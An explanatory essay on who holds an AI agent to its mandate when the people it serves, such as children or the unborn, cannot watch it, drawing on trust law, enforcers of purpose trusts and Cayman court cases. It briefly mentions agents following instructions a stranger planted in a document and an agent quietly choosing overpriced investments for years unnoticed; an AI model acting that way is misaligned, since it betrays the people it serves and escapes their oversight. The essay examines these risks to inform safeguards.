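# Who enforces an AI agent's mandate when the people it serves cannot watch

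## What is the problem when the people an AI agent serves cannot watch it?

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person holds and manages property for the benefit of others. People have long used trusts to provide for those who cannot manage property themselves or check on whoever does, such as small children, relatives with dementia and descendants not yet born. AI agents, AI systems that plan and take actions toward a goal with little step-by-step instruction, have begun to do similar work. They move money, keep records and deal with companies, sometimes for people who will never see what the agents did. Someone else then has to hold the agent to its instructions, because the people with the most to lose cannot do it themselves.

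Suppose a grandmother sets aside $10 million to pay for the education of her four grandchildren, aged three to sixteen, and any born later. She transfers the money to a trust company, which puts an AI agent in charge of it. The agent picks investments, pays school fees, prepares the tax forms, and decides whether a request for tutoring or a term abroad fits the grandmother's instructions.

### The education fund as a trust

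The grandmother is the settlor, the person who creates a trust and sets its terms. The trust company is the trustee, which holds the money and must use it as the terms require. The grandchildren, including any not yet born, are the beneficiaries. The trust company is also the agent's deployer, meaning that it put the agent to work and is legally responsible for it. The mandate is what the grandmother charged the company to do, for whom, and within what limits. The AI agent works under that mandate indirectly, through the company.

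A trustee is a fiduciary, someone who has undertaken to use a power loyally for others and not for their own profit. Courts are strictest about loyalty. If the trust company sold its own bonds to the fund without authority, a court would not ask whether the price was fair. The company must also manage with care and be impartial. The sixteen-year-old needs cash within two years, while a child born ten years from now needs the fund to grow, and the company has to weigh both. *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff, 2004) lists narrower rules that courts have developed around these duties, such as keeping trust property separate, minimising costs and giving beneficiaries information. A settlor may relax many of these duties but cannot authorise a trustee to act in bad faith.

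None of this helps the grandchildren unless somebody has standing, the legal right to bring a particular matter before a court, to sue the company. Under the traditional American rule that Sitkoff describes, only the beneficiaries have standing to sue over a breach once the trust is irrevocable. The grandmother who created the trust does not, unless she kept a benefit in it.

A beneficiary who sues and wins can recover the money from the trustee personally. The court can also remove the trustee, who still owes the debt after removal. A replacement trustee who unreasonably fails to discover and correct an earlier breach commits a new one, so replacements have a reason to check the old accounts. But disagreement with a trustee's decisions is not enough for removal. Courts have traditionally required dishonesty or a serious breach, and they are more reluctant to remove a trustee whom the settlor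 chose.

Unlike a trustee, an AI agent cannot be sued. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, points out that an agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the prospect of liability cannot deter it. Whatever legal status agents may later gain, a claim today must be brought against a person or a company. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) considers both the firms that supply AI agents and the people or businesses that use them. A user who fails to supervise an agent with reasonable care may have to pay for harm it does to others. For the education fund, the obvious defendant is the trust company. The agent has a trustee's power over other people's money, mostly out of their sight, but the threat of a lawsuit can influence it only through the company's decisions about how to build, instruct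 and check it.

### Ways of being unable to watch

The remedies all assume that the beneficiary notices when something is wrong and can act on it. An absent party is someone who cannot monitor the agent that serves them. People become absent parties for different reasons, and what would let them monitor the agent differs too.

Some of the people an agent serves do not exist yet. A grandchild born in 2035 has an interest in how the agent invests today but cannot object to anything it does before then. An everyday case is a couple who tell an agent to manage their savings and keep some back for a second child they hope to have. No notice or report can reach that child in time, so someone else has to speak for the child.

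Others exist but lack capacity, which means the law does not treat them as able to make the decision in question. One example is the three-year-old grandchild, who will gain capacity with age. Another is a father with dementia, who probably won't regain it, and whose daughter has an AI agent pay his bills and deal with his insurer. Sitkoff notes a parallel worry about durable powers of attorney, documents that let one person go on acting for another who has lost capacity and no longer monitors what is done for them.

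A beneficiary may also be alive and competent, but nobody can yet say who they are. Had the grandmother included "whoever my grandchildren marry", the trust would have had living beneficiaries who didn't know they were included. An AI agent that runs an apartment block's maintenance budget likewise serves future owners whom nobody can yet identify. It can keep this year's charges down by putting off the new roof, leaving people who have not yet bought their flats to pay for it.

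Other people cannot watch because nobody tells them that someone is acting for them. The grandmother might instruct the trust company not to tell the grandchildren about the fund until they turn twenty-five, for fear that they would stop working at school. Lawyers call this a silent trust. A clinic does something similar, usually without meaning to, when its AI agent chooses which patients to call in for a check-up and those left off the list never learn that it existed. Telling these people would fix the problem, but someone has decided against it or never thought of it.

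In the last case, which is less obvious and probably the most common with AI, people have the information but lack the time or skill to judge it. Suppose a shopkeeper has an agent that reorders stock and haggles with suppliers by email overnight. She can open every message, but reading them all would leave her no time to run the shop, and she might still not know whether the agent had accepted a bad price. The grandchildren's parents would be in the same position if the trust company sent them a monthly file with several hundred transactions and the agent's reasons for each.

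The education fund includes several of these people, and their situations change over time. In two years the eldest grandchild turns eighteen and can go to court in his own name. He will be the only beneficiary who can, but he will have little reason to protect the others if the agent spends too freely on current students, because he will be one of those students. Sitkoff similarly warns that beneficiaries might pay a trustee to hand out the capital early, against the settlor's limits. When only some beneficiaries can watch the trustee, only their interests put pressure on it.

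### Why the loss falls on whoever does not watch

Economists study arrangements like these as principal–agent problems. The principal relies on work that the agent, human or not, does. The problem arises when the agent has discretion that the principal cannot observe, which economists call hidden action. No contract can cover every situation in advance, and results alone do not show who was at fault. If the education fund loses 12 percent in a year, the family cannot tell from that number whether the agent chose badly or the market fell.

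Sitkoff uses a standard example from the literature. A broker sells a house on a 5 percent commission. With $10 worth of extra effort, the broker could raise the price by $100, which the owner would want. But the broker would receive only $5 of that $100, so the broker doesn't make the effort. A 15 percent commission would solve the problem in this case, but only giving the broker the entire proceeds would solve it in every case.

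Sitkoff, following the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, divides the costs of such mismatches, called agency costs, into three parts: what the principal spends on watching the agent, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains anyway. Suppose the fund's AI agent keeps picking investments that charge half a percentage point a year more than equally good ones. That comes to $50,000 in the first year, which is easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of a $10 million portfolio. If the investments would otherwise grow at 5 percent a year and nobody withdraws anything, the fund ends up about $2 million smaller after eighteen years. A reviewer might well have caught this for less than $50,000, but the beneficiaries with the most to gain are a three-year-old and children not yet born, who cannot hire one.

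Beneficiaries bear the loss because they are paid last. The trust company collects its fee and outside suppliers collect on their contracts whether the fund has done well or badly, and beneficiaries take what is left. Sitkoff suggests this as a reason for the rule that only beneficiaries may sue: the people who bear the gains and losses have the best incentive to sue when a case is worth bringing and to hold back when it is not. He adds that this requires at least one competent beneficiary with a large enough stake. No beneficiary of the education fund will meet that condition for the next two years, and after that one teenager will. Interests in a family trust also aren't traded, so there is no public price that falls when the trust is badly run, as there can be when investors who dislike how a company is run sell its shares.

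How much each person has at stake matters as much as competence. Sitkoff thinks lawsuits work better in family trusts, which have a few beneficiaries with a good deal of money in them, than in large corporations, where each shareholder has too little at risk to sue. An AI agent that handles small sums for a million customers looks more like the corporation. If it costs each customer $4, the total loss is $4 million, but no single customer has a reason to find out.

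Unlike most companies, a trust also has two sets of wishes for the trustee to answer to, the grandmother's and the grandchildren's, and these may differ. Sitkoff reads American law to mean that the trustee should do the best it can for the beneficiaries within the limits the settlor set. An ordinary agent who is unsure can ask, but once the grandmother has died, neither the trust company nor the AI agent can ask her what she meant, and the agent may be applying her sentence about "education" to a kind of course she had never heard of.

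Tritt, in *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, objects that Sitkoff's view of trusts assumes a conflict of interests between the parties and puts too much weight on maximising wealth. The objection has some force for families. An aunt who serves as trustee out of affection has little in common with the broker, and the grandmother may care more that a grandchild gets to study the cello than about the size of the fund. But the reasons to worry about AI agents don't depend on assuming selfishness. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that have no self-interest but end up serving outsiders because they treat everything they read as material to act on, including instructions a stranger has planted in a document. An agent can also misjudge. Either failure can leave the child as short of money at eighteen as selfishness would.

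The usual remedies for agency problems are better incentives, closer monitoring and the threat of enforcement. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) argues that all of these might fail with AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale. A commission or a lawsuit can still work on the trust company but not on the agent itself, so more depends on monitoring, which absent parties cannot do for themselves. Monitoring may be more feasible with an AI agent, because a company can record its actions far more fully than a human trustee's. But as Gabison and Xian point out, somebody has to design the system so that people can observe and understand what it is doing.

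### Why AI agents make the problem larger

The amount of work that people can hand over without looking is growing quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it by the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, or grows roughly tenfold a year if that pace holds. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that testers can check.

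The growth trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model still fails half the time on tasks at its horizon, so someone who delegates one has to check work that would take a skilled person more than three working days.

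Progress is also uneven across tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Developers can train a model much more easily on tasks where a computer can check success than on tasks where success is vague or slow to show. The education fund involves both kinds. Anyone can verify the next day whether the agent paid the right school the right fee, but it will not be clear until the 2050s whether spending $300,000 on the eldest grandchild's film degree leaves enough for a cousin born in 2035. After seeing a year of correctly paid fees, a family may well trust the agent to decide about the film degree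 too.

Ordinary consumers already have agents of this kind. OpenAI's are called Dots, and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which the company published in December 2026, describes them as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before the user asks. A Dot might notice that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, and start a refund request once the user approves. Dots, which compete with Meta's agent, Muse, can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They keep working after the user closes the app. They will soon have their own email addresses (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), and they can already sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens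 up*).

OpenAI requires the user to approve an agent's purchases. That is a sensible protection for the account holder. But when a daughter uses such an agent to run her father's affairs, it spends his money and the request for approval goes to her phone.

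## Who enforces a trust that has no beneficiary able to sue?

Judges faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because people left money in trust for things that cannot sue, such as a grave, a pack of hounds or friendship between nations. English courts mostly refused to recognise these trusts. Since the 1990s, lawmakers in the Cayman Islands, Jersey, many American states and Scotland have instead let the settlor appoint an enforcer, who holds the trustee to the terms of the trust and has the standing that a beneficiary would otherwise have.

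### The rule that somebody must be able to sue

The rule goes back to a will that gave money to the Bishop of Durham to spend on "benevolence and liberality". Those words went well beyond the legal definition of charity, and no particular person stood to receive anything. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), Sir William Grant held the trust void because there has to be "somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". The bishop appealed and lost in 1805. The appeal judge added that a court must be able to review how a trustee runs the trust and remedy mismanagement. The trust failed even though the bishop might have spent the money well, because nobody would have had the right to ask a court to stop him if he had spent it on himself. When a trust fails like this, the property goes to the next of kin, as Brown and Iwobi explain in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*.

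Under the beneficiary principle, a trust fails if nobody has a right to enforce it. Charities are exempt because a public official, in England the Attorney General, can sue on their behalf, but other worthy causes are not. In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), trustees held shares in the company behind *The Observer* newspaper for purposes that included "the preservation of the independence and integrity of newspapers". The judge struck the trusts down because nobody had a right that matched the trustees' duty. Heape (2008), in *Non Charitable Purpose Trusts in the Channel Islands*, notes that the Privy Council, which hears appeals from many Commonwealth countries, approved the principle in *Leahy v Attorney-General for New South Wales* (1959), a case about a gift to religious orders. The Privy Council reasoned that a purpose cannot sue, and that the Attorney General cannot sue for it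 unless it is charitable. George Bernard Shaw's plan to pay for a new forty-letter alphabet had failed on the same ground in 1957.

English courts have upheld a few trusts with no beneficiary able to sue. In *Re Dean* (1889), a judge upheld a yearly payment to look after a dead man's horses and hounds for fifty years. Other judges accepted trusts to maintain graves and monuments, to say private masses and, in 1934, to promote fox hunting. In these "trusts of imperfect obligation", the trustee may carry out the purpose, but nobody can force them to. Such trusts can now usually last no more than twenty-one years.

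The courts have since closed the list of exceptions. In *Re Endacott* (1960), a man left the rest of his estate to his parish council for "some useful memorial to myself". The Court of Appeal refused to treat this as another kind of monument, and one judge called the existing exceptions "troublesome and anomalous". But Brown and Iwobi cite a survey in which 53 percent of solicitors had been asked to put such a trust in a will.

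### What *Re Denley* decided

*Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) is harder to classify. The deed set land aside as a sports ground, mainly for a company's employees, which sounds like a non-charitable purpose. But the judge upheld the trust because it directly or indirectly benefited people whom a court could identify. If the trustees had locked the gates, the employees could have gone to court to have them opened, so the trust did not have the problem that made the bishop's trust fail.

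Lawyers still disagree about what kind of trust *Re Denley* involved. Some treat it as a true purpose trust, valid because "factual beneficiaries" can enforce it. Others, following a later decision in *Re Grant's Will Trusts* (1979), see an ordinary trust for people that specifies how they may enjoy the land. The difference matters if the employees would prefer cash. Under a rule from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who together hold the whole interest in a trust can agree to end it and divide the property. People who merely benefit from a purpose can insist that the land be used for it, but they can't sell the land. Brown and Iwobi report that one scholar, Alec Morris, accepts *Re Denley* as good law but considers it a dubious judicial invention.

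If the employees were only factual beneficiaries, they could enforce the trust without owning any part of it. A modern enforcer is in the same position, except that an enforcer need not benefit from the trust.

### Enforcement or ownership

The trust scholar David Hayton has long argued that this separation is harmless. A trust, he says, needs only someone who can bring the trustee to court, and the settlor can appoint that person. He disagreed with the traditional view, which he summed up in 2001 in a line that Brown and Iwobi quote: "Just as a car needs an engine, so a trust needs a beneficiary." He read Grant's words in *Morice* literally, as requiring somebody for whom a court can order performance, but not requiring that person to own an interest in the money.

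The Attorney General is the best evidence for this view, because English courts have for centuries allowed that official to enforce a charity's terms without having a personal interest in its money. Another scholar, Mark Pawlowski, follows Hayton in pointing to a type of loan that the House of Lords considered in *Barclays Bank v Quistclose* (1970). Someone who lends money for one stated purpose can reclaim it if the borrower uses it for anything else, which makes the lender a limited sort of enforcer. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the lender recovers his own money, while an appointed enforcer recovers money for a trust and is paid a fee.

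In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Bridget Crawford (2026) argues that the beneficiary principle was always an "enforcement institution", meant to ensure that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. She thinks lawmakers now permit trusts for pets, for frozen human remains and, most likely, for keeping an AI companion running indefinitely because the old rule had real limits. But she also argues that the change has pushed rights-holders aside and concentrated discretion in trustees. She would rename purpose trusts, impose stricter duties on those who run them, increase oversight, and cap their length and size. If the old rule only provided a monitor, removing it creates an obligation to provide another effective monitor.

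Other scholars argue that an arrangement without a beneficiary is not a trust at all. They rely on *Armitage v Nurse* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that excused trustees from liability for anything short of actual fraud, even gross negligence. But Lord Justice Millett said that a settlor could not go much further, because there is "an irreducible core of obligations owed by the trustees to the beneficiaries". At a minimum, the trustees must act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries' benefit, and the beneficiaries must be able to enforce this. Lionel Smith concludes that a trust with a purpose but no beneficiaries lacks this core and is void.

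That argument infers a lot from one sentence in *Armitage*. The case concerned a family trust whose beneficiary was suing, and nobody asked the court whether an appointee could have taken her place. It establishes that a settlor who wants a trust must leave the trustee answerable to somebody for honesty, but leaves open whether that person has to own the property.

The history doesn't settle the matter either. Morris says that accepting enforcers would undermine centuries of case law. Pawlowski and Jo Summers reply that the decisions stating the rule are fairly recent by the standards of trust law, and they cite a count of 65 cases in which English courts upheld purpose trusts. Paul Matthews reads *Morice* as a case about vagueness. On his reading, an enforcer would not have saved the bishop's trust, since neither the enforcer nor the judge could have said whether a given payment counted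 as "liberality". Whatever the history, this seems right in practice. It applies equally to an AI agent told to do "whatever is best for the family", because even someone with full authority to enforce that instruction may have no definite standard to apply.

The ownership argument is more persuasive on matters other than lawsuits. Alexandra Braun, writing about Scotland, warns of funds that nobody owns. If a father leaves money in trust for his son, the son's creditors can usually reach whatever the son is entitled to. If he leaves it for a private purpose, neither his own creditors nor the trustee's can reach it, and there is no beneficiary whose creditors could try. There is also no one who can agree to end the trust when it has stopped making sense. Appointing an enforcer solves neither problem. Hayton's answer works for the question of who can sue, but lawmakers who adopted it had to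 deal with the other two problems separately, through time limits or powers for a court to change the purpose.

### Laws that put an appointee in the beneficiary's place

The Cayman Islands passed the best-known of these laws, the Special Trusts Alternative Regime (STAR), in 1997, and it is now part of the islands' Trusts Act. A settlor must opt in expressly. A STAR trust may serve people, purposes or both, and may last for ever. Under section 100, quoted in Carey Olsen's *Muted voices*, a beneficiary "does not, as such, have standing to enforce the trust"; only the enforcer has standing. The grandmother could therefore put the education fund into a STAR trust, name every grandchild as a beneficiary, and leave all of them, including the adults, unable to sue.

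*A guide to Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2025), from Carey Olsen, a firm that sells advice on setting up these trusts, explains who can be an enforcer. The settlor usually names the enforcer at the start, though the trust's terms or a court can supply one later. The enforcer can be a company, the settlor, a beneficiary or a protector (someone other than the trustee who holds powers over the trust). An enforcer can have either a right or a duty to enforce the trust. Someone with only a right may see a breach and do nothing. The law therefore requires at least one fit and willing enforcer with a duty, unless a beneficiary of full capacity is an enforcer with the right.

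Under section 102, an enforcer can sue, demand information, inspect and copy documents, and recover lost property from the trustee or from outsiders, as a beneficiary of an ordinary trust could. Like a trustee, an enforcer can also recover expenses from the fund and ask the court for advice. If the education fund were a STAR trust, its enforcer could ask the trust company to explain how the company's AI agent had been choosing investments, but the grandchildren usually could not. Section 101 makes the enforcer a fiduciary with a duty to act responsibly, unless there is evidence that the settlor intended otherwise. A settlor can therefore appoint an enforcer but relax this duty, which would make the enforcer much less useful.

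Jersey has allowed non-charitable purpose trusts since 1996. Heape describes the rules through a 2007 bill in neighbouring Guernsey that closely followed Jersey's law. Under the bill, the enforcer may not profit from the office without permission and cannot also be the trustee, though the trustee's associate can take the job. The enforcer looks after only the purposes, while beneficiaries keep their own rights, and this can lead to disputes over who may sue. Heape's example, which is close to the grandmother's fund, is a trust "for the cultural education of my grandchildren". If this is a trust for a purpose, the enforcer can sue, but if it is a trust for people, the grandchildren can sue and the enforcer has no role under the statute. The two sides could spend much of the fund on settling the question. The Cayman law avoids this dispute by giving every right to the enforcer.

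American states mostly follow the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that each state can adopt and adjust. Section 408 covers trusts for animals, and section 409 covers other non-charitable purposes. West Virginia Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* is a typical version of section 409. A person named in the trust's terms may enforce it, or a person appointed by the court if the terms name nobody. If a court finds that the fund is larger than the purpose needs, the surplus goes back to the settlor or the settlor's heirs unless the terms direct otherwise, so the heirs have a reason to watch for an oversized fund. New Hampshire General Court's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary* also lets the trustee enforce the trust, which could help where one trustee needs to act against another, though a sole trustee is unlikely to sue himself.

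Before these statutes existed, drafters could provide for a pet by naming a human beneficiary. Rounds, in *Trusts for pets*, describes a trust that pays a caregiver a yearly sum for as long as he looks after the animal. The caregiver has standing to sue as a beneficiary, which satisfies the beneficiary principle. But he will sue to protect his payments, which doesn't ensure that anyone will sue if the animal goes hungry.

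Delaware's section 3556, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, is more detailed, and the AI company Anthropic has relied on it for the trust that chooses some of its directors. A trust's terms may give the enforcer, or some other person, exclusive standing. An enforcer is a fiduciary unless the terms provide otherwise, and anyone who accepts the office also accepts that Delaware's courts can hear claims about it. If a trust has no identifiable beneficiary, certain changes to its terms normally need the written consent or non-objection of every serving enforcer, so the enforcer takes over part of the beneficiaries' power to agree to changes as well as their power to sue.

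Scotland has gone furthest in letting people other than the appointee enforce the trust. The *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* calls the appointee a "supervisor", after people consulted on an earlier proposal objected to "enforcer". A supervisor is a fiduciary with a duty of care, cannot be a trustee, and by default has a beneficiary's rights to sue and to see documents. But anyone with an interest in the purpose may also ask a court to order the trustees to carry it out. None of this has been tested, and in September 2026 the Act's published text still showed the supervisor rules as not in force. The responsible minister had explained the delay in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* (Brown, 2024), saying she wanted most of the Act to start together with a separate order that would extend it to pension trusts.

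All these laws have to deal with an enforcer who dies, resigns or stops doing the work. In Cayman, once a trust has gone 30 days without a suitable enforcer, the trustee can ask the court to appoint one. Heape adds that the trustee has a duty to apply and faces a penalty for failing to. Guernsey's bill went further by making a purpose trust invalid if its terms did not provide for replacing the enforcer. Heape considers that drastic, since a court could appoint somebody. The trustee must also apply to have an enforcer removed if there is reason to think the enforcer is unfit or unwilling to act. The settlor, a law officer and anyone else with the court's permission may also apply.

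A dishonest trustee benefits from every month the enforcer's post is empty. Delaware and Scotland rely less on the trustee's honesty. In Delaware, unless the trust's terms rule it out, a person with a more specific interest in the purpose than the general public's may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. Section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code similarly lets anyone with an interest in an animal's welfare make such a request. In Scotland, the trustees or anyone else with an interest in the trust may apply. A supervisor there can resign by writing to the trustees, but the resignation has no effect if the supervisor sent it to make a breach of trust easier.

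### An enforcer who makes the decision: AA v JTC

Courts have published few decisions about enforcers, and the most useful recent ones come from one Cayman judge, Justice Ian Kawaley. *In the matter of AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, 2024) concerned a STAR trust that had purposes but no beneficiaries and held shares in a company. The trust deed required the trustee to use the rights attached to those shares as the enforcer instructed in writing. How the trustee used those rights was central to the trust's purposes. The enforcer had decided on an instruction but thought it momentous and wanted the court's approval before giving it.

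Trustees often seek this kind of approval, because a trustee who follows the court's advice is normally safe from later claims unless they obtained it by fraud, concealment or misrepresentation. The relevant section of the Act mentions only a "trustee or personal representative", so it was unclear whether an enforcer could apply. Kawaley read it together with section 102, which gives an enforcer a trustee's right to ask for advice, and with a court rule that expressly mentions enforcers. He had "little difficulty" in concluding that the enforcer could apply.

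He then asked, as he would have for a trustee, whether the enforcer had the power to take the step, whether it had genuinely concluded that the step served the trust's purposes, whether a reasonable enforcer could have reached that conclusion, and whether any conflict of interest should prevent approval. He was satisfied on each point. The enforcer had deliberated carefully, taken legal advice and disclosed matters that might be seen as conflicts. Kawaley approved the decision at the hearing on 12 February 2024 and gave his reasons in April.

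The ruling makes sense as a reading of the statute, but it also shows how far an enforcer's role can extend beyond enforcement. This enforcer was running the most important part of the trust, and the trustee, whom an enforcer exists to watch, had to obey. There was no beneficiary to object, and the judgment lists lawyers only for the enforcer and the trustee. The check on the enforcer's decision was a judge who relied on what the enforcer chose to show him, along with a threat to withdraw protection if the enforcer had hidden something.

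A family could accidentally recreate this with an AI agent. Suppose the grandmother appoints an uncle to oversee the trust company's agent and then gives him the power to direct its investments. If those investments go badly, the uncle who picked them is also the person with the authority to complain.

### Beneficiaries in court by courtesy: the G Trust

The G Trust litigation involved many angry beneficiaries. Two brothers ran a family business, and a Hong Kong trust held the shares in its holding company. After one brother died suddenly, the other, who controlled the body that could appoint trustees, arranged for the shares to move to a STAR trust in Cayman. The dead man's widow, a beneficiary of both trusts, challenged the transfer in a Hong Kong court. Collas Crill's *STAR Enforcer* (2025), an article from an offshore law firm, follows the dispute through five Cayman judgments between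 November 2023 and June 2025.

The Cayman trustee asked its local court for permission to take part in the Hong Kong case at the trust's expense. The court granted this in December 2023 on condition that the trustee stay neutral. The trustee also promised to give 28 days' notice before selling or voting the shares. It invited two groups of family members into these proceedings. The court called the widow and her two daughters the B beneficiaries and the other group the A beneficiaries.

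A side issue then tested how far the invitation went. The trustee had found a possible mistake in a deed that affected who the beneficiaries were, and planned to ask a court to correct it. The B beneficiaries argued that somebody should oppose the correction and that they were best placed to do so. Kawaley at first inclined to agree, but changed his mind after written arguments from all sides. He decided that the court did not need anyone to argue the other side, and that if it turned out to need someone, the enforcer should do it. According to Carey Olsen, which acted in the case, the judge described a beneficiary's voice in a STAR trust as "far more muted" than in an ordinary one. A court could therefore decide who the family trust's beneficiaries were with only the enforcer entitled to oppose the trustee.

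Meanwhile, one day after the Cayman order became final, the B beneficiaries had asked the Hong Kong court to put the shares under a receiver, an independent manager. This breached the order's confidentiality terms. The Cayman court ordered them to stop, and they withdrew the application but filed a new one a week later. In the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands' *In the Matter of the G Trust* (2024), Kawaley let the trustee seek another injunction and described the B beneficiaries' conduct as an abuse of process. He added that the law gave the enforcer the authority to vindicate beneficiaries' interests, and that both family groups were taking part only informally, "effectively as a courtesy".

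The widow and her daughters were among the people whose interests the enforcer was supposed to defend. With the A beneficiaries' support, he then asked the court to make them pay the other parties' costs out of their own pockets. Kawaley found that they had "flagrantly breached" his confidentiality orders, and refused to let them recover their own costs of two hearings from the trust. But he did not think their behaviour was disgraceful enough to make them pay the other parties' costs.

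By then a two-day hearing about costs had itself cost more than $1 million. The B beneficiaries had offered to settle. The enforcer thought the offer looked acceptable, but the A beneficiaries ignored it. In June 2025 Kawaley praised the enforcer for encouraging a compromise. He let the enforcer and the A beneficiaries take their costs from the disputed assets, but ordered the A beneficiaries to pay half of what the B beneficiaries had spent.

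According to Collas Crill, these decisions put to rest any doubts about the office. They do show an enforcer with no money at stake using his own judgment, roughly as one would hope. He opposed the widow's side when its tactics were draining the fund, and backed its offer when the other side wouldn't listen.

The case is less reassuring about the widow's original complaint, which was that the shares should never have entered the Cayman trust. An enforcer's job is to see that the trustee carries out the trust, and it is hard to see why he would try to empty it. The widow could presumably bring her claim because she was also a beneficiary of the older Hong Kong trust. A beneficiary of the STAR trust alone could not have sued to enforce it, even if she suspected its trustee of wrongdoing.

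### What goes missing when only the enforcer may sue

In an ordinary trust with six adult beneficiaries, any of them might notice a breach and act on it. Some may be lazy or under the trustee's influence, but the trustee still has to worry about the others. A STAR trust can leave only one person, the enforcer, able to act. The beneficiaries usually cannot see the accounts, so it is hard for them even to tip off the enforcer. Section 100 also denies them, as beneficiaries, any enforceable right against the enforcer, so they have little recourse if the enforcer does not act on a tip-off.

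That leaves the trustee to deal with an enforcer who does nothing. Matthews observed in the 1990s that one cannot seriously imagine a trustee suing an enforcer for failing to sue the trustee. Heape compares this to expecting a company to dismiss its auditor for being too easy on it, and suggests replacing enforcers after a fixed period, as many countries do with auditors, before they become friends with the trustee. The Scottish Act hasn't fully solved this. Brown and Iwobi point out that it contains no penalty for a supervisor who fails to act, and that it isn't obvious who a supervisor owes fiduciary duties to when there are no beneficiaries.

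The enforcer also lacks a beneficiary's stake in the trust, and that stake was Sitkoff's reason for letting only beneficiaries sue. An enforcer who ignores a $500,000 loss to the trust loses no money himself. If the settlor is the enforcer, he may care more about keeping his plan intact than about whether it still suits his children.

Defenders of STAR reply that beneficiaries' incentives are not so good in practice. Carey Olsen's guide says that an independent enforcer can stop beneficiaries "prone to disagreement" from spending the fund on speculative claims, and Kawaley described the regime as designed to minimise such disputes. A beneficiary who sues also has her own share in mind, and may be willing to wreck an arrangement that suits everyone else. Defenders add that settlors who want beneficiaries to have a say can make one of them an enforcer. A private appointee may also act sooner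 than an Attorney General who is responsible for thousands of charities.

The G Trust is some evidence against the claim about waste. The beneficiaries had no standing, yet the family's litigation still led to five Cayman judgments and a million-dollar hearing about who should pay for the other proceedings. The litigation might have been worse without the regime, and much of it concerned a transfer from another trust. Too few cases have been published to say whether STAR trusts lose less to litigation than ordinary trusts, and none of the sources defending STAR trusts gives a count.

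The stronger defence applies to people who could never have sued anyway. A three-year-old loses nothing when the law gives an enforcer the right to take her trustee to court, and neither does an unborn grandchild. Without the enforcer they would have nobody, or perhaps a parent who is too busy. The argument does not extend to the eldest grandchild once he turns eighteen. Taking away his right to sue protects the fund from bad claims, but it also protects the trust company when his claims are good. A law can appoint an enforcer for the youngest and still let him sue. Scotland's Act does roughly that by allowing both the supervisor and anyone else with an interest in the purpose to go to court. A resentful teenager might then bring a hopeless case, but a judge can throw it out.

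## Who acts for beneficiaries who are unborn, under age or kept uninformed?

Most family trusts have no appointed enforcer. The beneficiaries can sue, and a three-year-old has the same right to do so as an adult, but someone else has to use it for her. A trust company that wants to settle a dispute also needs an agreement that will still bind her when she grows up, and she is too young to sign one. American courts can appoint a representative for her or accept the consent of a relative who has the same interest. In England, a judge can consent for her when the family wants to change the trust.

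### A representative for one case

A guardian ad litem is a person whom a court appoints to look after someone's interests in a particular case. Suppose the education fund's trust company asks a court to approve its accounts, which would protect it from most later claims about them. The grandchildren are all under age, so the judge appoints a guardian ad litem for them and for any born later. The guardian is usually a lawyer with no ties to the trust company. The guardian reads the trust deed and the accounts, questions the trust company, and tells the judge whether approval would be in the children's interests.

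Who pays for this protection depends on the state and the judge, but the money often comes from the trust, and so from the children themselves. The expense is easily worthwhile for a $10 million fund, but a careful review of a $60,000 fund could cost more than any mistake it found.

The Uniform Trust Code gives the role a wider scope. The drafters' comments, included in a Kansas Judicial Council edition, explain that they chose the word "representative" to signal the difference. A representative can receive notices and agree to settlements even if nobody has gone to court, and can act for several people at once. She may also consider the "general benefit accruing to the living members" of the family. That makes sense for a child who will grow up in that family, but a representative could also use it to justify giving away the child's money.

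In most versions of the code, including the one Maine enacted, only a court can appoint the representative. Kansas's drafting committee added a provision allowing the trustee to hire one. This avoids a court hearing, but it lets the trustee pick the person who will decide whether to forgive the trustee's mistakes.

A court appoints a guardian ad litem only when there is a question to decide. If the trust company never asks for approval and no relative complains, its AI agent could keep choosing overpriced investments for years without anyone checking on the children's behalf.

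### When a relative can bind the child

Hiring a lawyer for every question would be slow and expensive, so the code also lets relatives act. A parent may represent a minor or unborn child if no court has appointed someone to manage the child's affairs. Other adults can do so through virtual representation, in which a person with a "substantially identical interest" in a question represents people who can't act for themselves. Maine Revised Statutes' *Representation by person having substantially identical interest*, a typical version, covers people who are under age, unborn or incapacitated, and people whom the trustee cannot reasonably identify or find. It does not cover a competent adult who has no time to read the accounts.

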